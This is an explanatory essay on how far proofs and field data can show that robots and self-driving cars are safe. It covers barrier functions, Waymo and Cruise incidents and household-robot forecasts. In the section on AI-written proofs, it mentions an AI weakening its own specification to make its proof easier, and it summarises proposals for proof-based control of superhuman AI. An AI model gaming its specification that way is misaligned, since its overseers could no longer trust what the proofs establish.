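Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. h may fall quickly when it is large, but when it is zero, the right-hand side is also zero, so h cannot fall further. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys the inequality therefore never leaves the safe states. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) applies the rule to a humanoid robot with α set to 0.75.

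Take a delivery robot driving straight towards a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres, v its speed, and b the hardest it can brake. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is the distance left over:

```
h = d − v² / (2b)
```

If u is the robot's acceleration, the inequality works out as

```
u ≤ b · (α · h / v − 1)
```

With b at 2 m/s², α at 0.75 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the robot needs one metre to stop, and the limits are as follows:

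| Distance from the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 1 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | −0.5 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

Full braking always satisfies the inequality while h is at least zero, so the robot has a permitted command at all such times. A small program called a safety filter takes each command from the robot's planner and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the inequality. The proof holds even if the planner is a neural network that nobody understands or a program whose behaviour is undecidable in general.

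The proof depends on b. Suppose a person steps out one metre ahead of the robot and stands still. On a dry floor the robot stops just in time. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², it hits the person at 1.4 m/s. If the person steps out half a metre ahead, h is already negative and the theorem does not apply, even on a dry floor.

Engineers also have to find a barrier function for places more complicated than a corridor with one wall. *Safe-SAGE* (Yang, Bena and colleagues, 2026), from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), builds one for robots that walk among people. The robot combines laser and camera data into a map five metres square, then calculates the barrier function, h, by solving Poisson's equation, a method from Bahati (2025). The same equation describes the height of a membrane pinned down along the edges of the obstacles and pushed up everywhere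 else, so h is zero at every obstacle and positive in the free space between them.

An ordinary barrier function treats a person and a chair of the same size alike. Yang and colleagues use an image-recognition network to identify people, and make the robot start avoiding them earlier than it does furniture. In one test, a person hemmed a four-legged robot in against three walls. The robot came to rest about 32 centimetres from the centre of the remaining space, on the side away from the person. With a filter that gave people and walls equal weight, it stayed near the centre. Yang and colleagues also tested the system in a hallway and a crowded cafeteria, and on a humanoid robot, and report that safety held in all the hardware trials.

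Their theorem covers a simplified robot that moves at exactly the commanded velocity and keeps facing the same way. They acknowledge that the proof has a gap when the robot turns, and describe two ways to close it. They write that errors in the map are "the practical bound on safety enforcement". If the robot fails to detect a glass door, h is positive inside the door, and the filter will let the robot walk into it. The map updates only about 15 times a second, so a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels about ten centimetres between updates.

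Zewe (2026), in *Planning system ensures a robot's flight path will remain collision-free*, describes a planner from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that guarantees a safe path for a drone in unmapped places with unknown moving obstacles. Such a guarantee needs some limit on how the obstacles move, because no drone can escape an obstacle that is fast enough.

A further assumption is that the robot can stop safely. For a wheeled robot or a factory arm, engineers can certify an emergency stop that cuts the power. A humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) connected a humanoid to a certified chain of safety equipment, including a light curtain and an emergency-stop button. They could use established methods to certify the chain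 outside the robot, but not the robot's reaction to the signal. A humanoid needs its balancing software to stop safely, so that software also needs a proof.

### Cars that are never to blame

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They wanted a proof of safety because, they argued, testing could never establish a sufficiently low death rate. Demonstrating a rate of one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers might have to start again after every change to the software.

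The rules are meant to guarantee that the car never causes a collision, and that there would be no collisions if every road user followed them. They are not meant to guarantee that the car will never be in a collision, because that is impossible for any car. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, has nowhere to go if the car beside it swerves into it.

The best-known rule sets the gap a car must leave behind the car in front:

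```
gap = v·r + a·r²/2 + (v + a·r)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)
```

The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed w. The formula assumes that the front car brakes no harder than B, and that the rear car accelerates at no more than a during its reaction time r and then brakes at b or harder. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last term gives the shortest distance in which the front car can stop. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

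Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. With r at 1 second, a at 2 m/s², b at 4 m/s² and B at 8 m/s², the required gap is 56.5 metres. Now suppose the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly. In the formula's worst case, the rear car needs 81.5 metres to stop, so it hits the front car at about 51 km/h. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the front car brakes at no more than B.

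More cautious numbers make the car harder to drive in traffic. If the road under the rear car may be slippery enough to halve its braking, the required gap grows to 117 metres, and other drivers will keep moving into it. Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast showed in 2019 that slopes, bends and changes in grip can undermine the guarantee, especially if conditions change while the car is braking. They also showed that allowing for the worst case can leave a car with very little freedom to move. They proposed dividing the car's surroundings into many narrow sets of conditions, each with its own numbers. The proof then holds only if the car correctly identifies its current conditions.

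The rules also depend on the positions and speeds of other road users, which the car has to measure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treated perception errors as a separate, statistical problem, and suggested combining sensing systems that fail independently of one another. The safety argument therefore still relies partly on miles driven, though fewer are needed if the systems really do fail independently.

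This approach has an advantage over a controller with no stated assumptions, because a regulator can compare its assumptions, such as how hard other cars will brake, with measurements. IEEE standard 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that such models should consider. But a proof that a car is not to blame is a weak reason to expect few collisions, because the number of collisions depends on how often other people break the assumptions.

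### Bugs in proved software

Proofs about software can also leave gaps, even though software has a simpler environment than a car. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and keep their data consistent. All three had machine-checked proofs of correctness, but the team found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

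Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. In one case, the proof assumed that reading the disk would work, but a server that failed while writing to its disk crashed again when it restarted and tried to read the incomplete record.

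Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah had found a similar pattern in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. In work published in 2011, they generated random C programs to find compilers that translated them wrongly. They reported more than 325 bugs to developers and found some in every compiler they tested, including CompCert, whose developers had proved that its central stages preserve a program's meaning.

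The bugs in CompCert were outside those stages or in its description of the hardware. For example, it sometimes produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which does not fit in the 16 bits the processor reserves for it. The formal description of the processor left out this limit. After the developers fixed the faults in the unproved parts, Yang and colleagues tested the newer version for about six years of processor time without finding another wrong translation.

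The halting theorem does not explain these bugs, because the proved code met its specification and even a perfect general checker would have approved it. The studies also give a reason to trust proofs, since the proved parts were far more reliable than comparable unproved software. For a robot, the equivalents of the disk and the network are its cameras, motors and brakes, which are much harder to describe correctly.

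### Proofs written by AI

Most software has not been proved correct because the proofs take too much work. The best-known verified operating-system kernel, seL4, has about 8,700 lines of C, and its developers estimate that proving them correct took around 20 person-years. AI is rapidly reducing this work. In September 2025 a group including the physicist Max Tegmark published a benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. For each one, an AI had to write a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets the specification. General-purpose models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Claude to produce the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean's developers certified.

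AI has also started to prove properties of software of practical size. In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a version of the compression library zlib that AI had written in Lean, along with a proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The programmer Kiran Gopinathan then ran it on many test inputs and found no faults in the proved code, but did find one in the part that reads archive files, which had no proof, and a memory error in the runtime that Lean programs rely on.

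AI can deal with some of these gaps by making proofs easier to write. Developers could now prove the correctness of the connecting layers where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs, and prove a robot's software again after every update. A sound verifier would also reject fewer good programs, since AI could find proofs that programmers had no time to write. AI may also make some of the tools easier to build. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 neural-network contest, was largely coded by AI, and the organisers list no wrong answers from it.

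Making proofs easier to produce does not help if the specification is wrong. If a sorting program is required only to produce output in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. An AI that writes both the specification and the proof can make its work easier by requiring too little, and a person has to check for this. Proof also cannot establish how slippery a pavement is. Somebody has to measure it, and the measurement may be out of date after rain.

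Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who runs Self-Aware Systems, made the most ambitious proposal of this kind in 2023. In *Provably Safe Systems*, they argue that proof is the only way to control AI that surpasses humans. Powerful AI would write programs and proofs that those programs meet human requirements, and hardware would run only programs with valid proofs. People would not have to trust or understand the AI that found the proof. They also suggest using AI to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to prove correct.

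Undecidability is not a serious objection to a plan that rejects unproved programs. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raises a different objection, that every verifier needs another verifier to check it. Small proof checkers that several groups write independently reduce the risk of a faulty verifier, but they cannot remove it.

Andrew Dickson raises objections that are harder to answer in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification. He argues that the most serious dangers from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, for which nobody has a model precise enough to support a proof. A requirement such as "do not help anyone make a dangerous virus" depends on biology that researchers do not fully understand. Even a good model needs accurate data about the current state of the world, which may be impossible to collect.

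A 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, makes the world model an explicit part of the design, alongside the specification and the verifier. They suggest that the model can represent its own uncertainty, and that a monitor can switch the system to a safe fallback when observations contradict the model. This suits a delivery robot that detects its wheels slipping and has time to slow down, but it helps less when harm is the first sign of a mistake.

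Dickson also points out that a proof about a physical machine is less portable than a proof about code. Anyone can download a program with its proof and check that the two match. To rely on a proof about a robot, a buyer also has to know that this particular robot has the brakes, sensors and wiring the proof describes, and that they have not worn out since the last inspection.

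## What happens to robots working among people and traffic

A safety proof depends on assumptions about brakes, sensors and other people, and only experience shows how often those assumptions fail. Driverless cars have the most detailed record. In the United States, companies must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis, also publishes how far its cars have driven.

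### Waymo's crashes and the human baseline

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Both numbers include crashes that somebody else caused.

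| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its intervals only as bars on a chart, so the intervals here come from a standard calculation for rare events. They account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the human baseline.

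Waymo built that baseline from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Roughly 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raised the human figure for reported injuries to account for them. Without this correction, the expected number would fall to about 700 and the reduction to about 74%. The other two rows don't include this correction.

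A comparison of self-driving cars with human drivers has to count crashed vehicles, because counting crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. In 2022 American drivers had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles.

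The comparison with human drivers is imperfect. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. None of the five cities gets much snow. The baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. A taxi without a driver also has fewer people in it to injure. That cannot explain the whole difference in injuries, because airbags open in empty cars too, and they opened in Waymo's own cars 95% less often than in human-driven ones.

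The reduction in injuries has changed little as the distance driven has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis that found an 80% reduction over 7.1 million miles.

Waymo's own researchers did these analyses. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how its researchers removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes for the driverless cars, 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's figure. The overall reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4%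 higher than human drivers'.

IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage but does not show how often the cars crash.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and better software can prevent only some of them, since another driver can run into a car that is waiting properly at a red light.

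The figures describe a whole service, not just a program. Waymo decides where and in what weather its cars drive, and people at remote centres answer queries that the cars send in unusual situations. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The record shows how safe the service is under these conditions, but not how safely a car would drive by itself in an unfamiliar town.

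In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes two opposite reactions to such statistics. A neurosurgeon compares driverless cars to a drug that works so well that doctors end the trial early and give it to everyone. A critic who co-wrote a book on driverless cars objects that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths, and that a drug company could not excuse them by arguing that the patients would have died anyway. But drug trials have a comparison group precisely because some patients would have died anyway. Patients die during many successful cancer trials, and what matters is whether fewer die with the drug than without it. Wilson's objection to letting cars make life-and-death decisions should be judged by the same comparison, which now favours the cars for serious injuries.

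### How far a car must drive to show that it rarely kills

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The difficulty follows from a short calculation known as the rule of three. Suppose that a fleet has a fixed, small probability r of a death in each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of no deaths in n miles is

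```
(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−r·n)
```

This chance falls to 5% when r·n equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. If r were any higher, a record of n miles without a death would be a surprise of less than one in twenty. After such a record, the upper 95% limit on the rate is therefore

```
r ≤ 3/n
```

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to US roads, where about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. No test fleet of the time could have covered that distance in a reasonable number of years. Kalra and Paddock concluded, in an abstract that Schneier reproduces, that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the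 human rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which would require 214 to 273 million miles without a death.

A commercial service can cover that distance, but only once its cars are already on the road. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) drew on about one million driverless miles from Waymo and three quarters of a million from Cruise, a rival then owned by General Motors. By March 2026, Waymo was reporting more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, its total would have reached about 360 million by early December 2026, not counting other companies' fleets.

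But the rule of three applies only to a record with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car crashed into vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human baseline also counts crashes involving blameless drivers, so a fair comparison has to count this one. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the distance needed to match Kalra and Paddock's rate rises to about 435 million miles. The national death rate is also a poor baseline for Waymo, because it includes country roads and freeways.

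Even 275 million miles without a death would have shown only that self-driving cars were probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate similar to the human one would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. At 4 million miles a week, that would take more than 40 years.

Small numbers cause the same problem in the published results. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

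Simulation can provide some evidence without waiting for deaths. Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, and put the company's software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These results depend on how accurate the reconstructions are.

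A crash rate also averages over many versions of the software, so a fault in a new release may hardly change it. A failure without a collision, such as a car that stops and blocks an intersection, does not affect the rate. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

### Cars that stopped in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at intersections and added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service that evening.

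Waymo published an explanation three days later. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that its software has interpreted the situation correctly. During the power cut, so many cars sent these requests that a backlog built up, and some of them waited in the road for a response.

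Such an arrangement can break down abruptly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 cars share ten remote workers. Each worker takes 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends a question once every two hours, which adds up to about eight a minute, and the workers keep up easily. In a power cut each car sends a question after every ten minutes of driving. The workers can still answer only 20 a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 50 minutes on average. It drives for ten of those minutes and waits for 40, so about 800 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment.

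The software had a suitable rule for dark traffic lights, and the cars could generally apply it. But human support ran short because one event made many cars need it at once. Solving the halting problem would not have shortened the queue for support. Daylight's warning that cars with the same software can fail together is more relevant here than Turing's theorem.

Stopping is a fallback that interrupts the trip to protect safety, but a car stopped at an intersection can itself create danger by blocking a fire engine. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more readily. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. Reducing them lets more cars finish their trips, but it also removes a check when the software has misread the intersection.

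### A fallback that caused harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's recall report attributed the second movement to the collision-detection software, which had classified the crash as a side impact and responded by moving the car out of traffic. Exponent, a consultancy that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the woman's feet and lower legs had remained in view of one of the car's cameras. The car's software briefly detected her legs but did not identify them as part of a person or keep track of them. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact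 and would have investigated before driving on.

Faulty perception is therefore part of the explanation, but the design was also at fault. Pulling over after a collision is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software started to pull over without confirming this. A proof that the car always pulls over after a minor collision would have been correct, but it would not have helped the woman under the car. Cruise changed the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash.

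California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the collision and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In September 2025 Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping or slowing down for school buses. The company explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers submit to the regulator.

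The software was supposed to keep a car stationary for a bus, but also to keep it out of the way of priority vehicles, which include buses. These two requirements caused no known problems together until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and drove the car on to clear the way. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

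A perfect program checker could have found the conflict before the August release reached the streets, if it had been given a precise version of the rule about buses. No such checker exists for all software, but engineers could prevent this particular fault with a filter that blocks any command to move while a bus ahead is flashing its lights. The filter would still depend on the car recognising the bus and its lights.

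The correction did not end the violations. The Austin school district documented 19 of them and asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to the company to ask whether it would comply. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the correction had been adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it.

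The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, gives preliminary findings on a 12 January 2026 incident in Austin in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them behind the Waymo.

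Wilson thought that no algorithm can fully reproduce people's ability to know when to call for help. Here the car called for help at the right moment, and the person gave the wrong answer. The statistical guarantee for robots that ask for help holds only if the person chooses correctly, so it would not have covered this case. Remote support can fail through human error even when there are enough workers.

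### Floods, roadworks and a child in the road

Waymo issued two more recalls in 2026 because its software handled common hazards badly. NHTSA said that on faster roads a car might slow down and then drive into standing water. A month later, NHTSA said cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo plans to fix the second fault by making the software detect construction zones, which suggests that perception was at least part of the problem.

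In both cases, Waymo first restricted its service while engineers worked on the software. It tightened the weather limits and updated its maps because of the floods, and cut back freeway driving because of the construction zones. In practice, such restrictions correspond to a narrower environment model. They make the cars safer without making them more capable, and passengers lose trips that a human driver might have completed. Daylight's term "corner cases" fits how the company discovered these hazards, one at a time, although a flooded road is an ordinary hazard.

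A collision can also happen when a car detects the danger and responds. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and that the child had minor injuries. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about four metres to stop from that speed, even if it reacts instantly. If a child runs out closer than that, no program can prevent the collision by braking. From 10 mph the same car needs less than a metre and a half. People have to specify how slowly a car should pass a school, weighing a child's safety against the delay to traffic.

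### Robots in warehouses, homes and restaurants

Success rates for other working robots are scarce and harder to compare. Cars can be compared by miles driven, but for other robots one company may count attempts, another hours of work, and another only the tasks it has chosen for its robot.

Warehouses are the easiest of these settings because the employer controls the surroundings. In May 2025 Amazon presented Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch that puts goods into crowded storage compartments. Amazon's engineers reported more than 500,000 such placements in a working warehouse, at about the speed of a person. The company said Vulcan could handle about 75% of the item types in its warehouses and would pass an item to a person if it could not move it. Amazon planned for people to handle the other 25%, so that share is not a failure rate, but it does show that a robot can be useful without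 doing the whole job.

Factories can narrow the task further. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure's targets were to place more than 99% of the parts correctly and to need no human intervention during a shift. The robots did one repetitive task at a fixed station, so their results are a poor guide to how they would perform in a kitchen.

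Homes are less predictable, and remote workers there may do much more than answer questions. The company 1X began taking orders for a household robot, NEO, in October 2025. If NEO has not learned a chore, an employee can operate it remotely with the owner's permission. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried NEO before its launch, a person controlled it throughout. A household could get its dishes washed this way without learning much about what the robot's own program can do.

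Open Forum's *Robots can't do everything* (2023), by a team at Monash University in Australia, describes delivery robots that had trouble recognising people in wheelchairs on shared footpaths, and restaurant robots that could not get through narrow aisles or past customers' bags and coats. The first is a perception problem, but robots may be unable to solve the second by themselves, because a robot that recognises a bag perfectly may still have no room to go around it and no arm to move it.

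People adapt to these limits. The Monash team reports that restaurant workers used their robot only when the dining room was less crowded. In an experiment about a lost child in a shopping centre, people wanted to make the decisions about the child and leave the robot to give directions to the shops.

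## What robotics researchers expect, and whether the halting problem supports them

Roboticists who advise modest expectations mostly draw on experience with machines and customers. Rodney Brooks, one of the best known, has worked on robots for about five decades and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, he warns companies against making a robot look more capable than it is. A Roomba looks like a flat disk, so nobody expects it to climb stairs. Brooks also wants robots to leave people in control, especially when the robots fail. Hospital robots take that control away when they wait in front of lifts or get in the way of nurses rushing a patient to treatment.

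In his third law, Brooks predicts that a technology that works in the laboratory needs at least ten more years of steady improvement to work 99.9% of the time. Every ten years after that adds another nine, so 99.99% takes about 20 years. Brooks bases the rule on his career and offers no measurements to support it.

Brooks writes that robots will "inevitably" fail at times, but gives a different reason from Wilson's claim that every algorithm reaches a limit. A computer carries out a program's instructions consistently, and trouble starts when the program relies on false assumptions about the physical world. For example, on the 8,354th attempt, an object may be slightly out of place or a person may do something unusual, with no engineer there to help. A perfect halting checker would not prevent these failures, because they depend on the robot's surroundings as well as its program.

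In Robohub's *A crisis of expectations* (2013), Alan Winfield, a robotics professor in Bristol, argued that the public knows robots mainly from films, that the press describes robots as having feelings, and that researchers promise too much to win grants. He partly blamed roboticists for the press reports, because they use phrases like "intelligent robot" as shorthand for a robot that behaves as if it were intelligent. His argument is a good reason to distrust headlines, but it does not show how capable robots can become.

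*14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) lists what a broadly capable robot would need. A human hand has roughly two dozen ways to bend and about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands have more joints, but none combines a human hand's flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability. A robot also has to find things in a cluttered room, change its plan when a bolt sticks, and know whether a nursing-home resident's uneven step is normal for that person. Newman warns that a demonstration video may show the only success in 100 attempts.

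Kai Olav Ellefsen, a roboticist at the University of Oslo, raises another problem in Digi.no's *Fem grunner til at det ikke finnes virkelig intelligente roboter* (2026), a Norwegian article on why truly intelligent robots don't exist yet. A robot retrained on new data may lose abilities it had before, and its engineers may not know which ones. Ellefsen also mentions the shortage of training data and the danger of a heavy robot falling on a child.

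None of these obstacles comes from computability theory. *Creativistic Philosophy* (2026), a series of essays on the limits of formalization, does use computability theory, but to argue that no universal algorithm could automate programming completely, because no algorithm can list all the computable functions that give an answer for every input. Suppose an algorithm did produce such a list, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. The function that takes n to fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and give an answer for every input, but it would differ from each fₙ at input n, so it would not be on the list.

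A coding agent that writes only programs sure to finish will therefore miss some computable function, but the proof does not show that anyone needs a function the agent misses. A household needs a finite number of programs, and for any finite collection of computable functions, there is an algorithm that lists a program for each.

### Twenty steps in a row

Small error rates are a better reason to expect failure. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, consider a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time. It makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

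Errors also compound when a chore has many steps. Suppose a robot empties a dishwasher in 20 steps, all of which have to succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the robot completes the chore with probability

```
p^20
```

| Success per step | Chores completed | Failed chores in a year, at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 81.8% | 66 |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 7 |
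| 99.995% | 99.9% | about one every three years |

To complete 99.9% of its chores, the robot can fail at only one step in 20,000. If single steps improved at the rate in Brooks's third law, raising their success rate from 99.9% to 99.995% would take about 13 years, because failures would have to fall by a factor of 20 and each factor of ten takes a decade.

Real failures are seldom independent. If the robot fails at all 20 steps in the same 1% of homes, because their kitchens are too dark for its cameras, it completes 99% of chores. If no two failures occur in the same chore, it completes only 80%. A robot with a 99% success rate on each step can therefore complete anywhere from 80% to 99% of chores, so engineers have to test it on whole chores to find the actual rate.

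Retrying helps a great deal. If a robot with 99% success per step notices every failure and can retry once with the same chance of success, it completes 99.8% of its chores. If it notices only nine failures in ten, it completes 97.8%, and most of the remaining failures are ones it did not notice. Retrying does not help when the first attempt does lasting damage, such as breaking a glass.

Anyone with a robot and a dishwasher can test these predictions. The halting theorem doesn't imply any failure rate, and it would be true whether the robot never broke a glass or broke one every morning.

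### Reasons to expect faster progress

Other researchers expect robots to enter daily life soon, and some have recently changed their minds. Rachman and colleagues report that Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, now expects it to take five to ten years. Tan would have said "probably not in my lifetime" three years ago and "maybe 10 years" two years ago. In September 2025, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his median estimate for when robots could run a household entirely by themselves was about 2030.

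The main evidence for such forecasts is that robots have begun to handle places and objects they were not trained on. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that a robot had cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes. The company varied the number of homes in the training data and found that, with about 100, the robot did nearly as well in a new home as a robot whose training had included that home. This is encouraging for Ellefsen, who hopes that more data will help robots generalise better, as it did for language models. But Ellefsen says nobody knows how much data robots need.

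In November 2025 the company described a way for robots to learn from their own attempts and from human corrections. The method roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours. Under Brooks's rule, halving failures takes three years, but the rule is about products that already work 99.9% of the time, and common failures are usually easier to remove than rare ones. The espresso run, on a single machine, also falls short of a half-joking test for an intelligent robot that Ellefsen mentions, which is to make coffee in 100 different homes.

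Data is also becoming less scarce. Generalist, another robotics company, reported in the same month that it had 270,000 hours of recordings of real objects being handled, and that its robots' performance improved predictably with more of this data. But these companies choose which tasks to report.

Cheap parts are another reason for optimism. Brooks (2025) agrees on this point in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, calling the present a golden age for putting robots to work. Smartphones have made cameras and motion sensors cheap, electric scooters have done the same for motors and batteries, and a three-dollar processor now outperforms the main computer of a robot from 15 years ago.

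Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoid robots in 2024, and Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, a nearly sixfold increase each year. One chief executive has forecast that humanoids will be in 10% of US homes by 2030. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, replies that no technology has ever spread nearly that fast. Ten per cent of US homes is about 13 million. Even if every humanoid shipped from 2026 onwards went to an American home, shipments would have to more than triple each year to reach that number by the end of 2030. Recent growth has been faster, but from a tiny base. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very high for a complex technology.

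A reader of Brooks's blog suggested that such cycles are getting shorter. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks dismissed this as the mistake of thinking that "this time is different". The examples in the post do show that past cycles were long. A self-driving car was already on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and driverless taxis are still rare in most of the United States. But we can't tell from past delays whether AI has changed the pace, and Brooks gives no figures on that in his reply.

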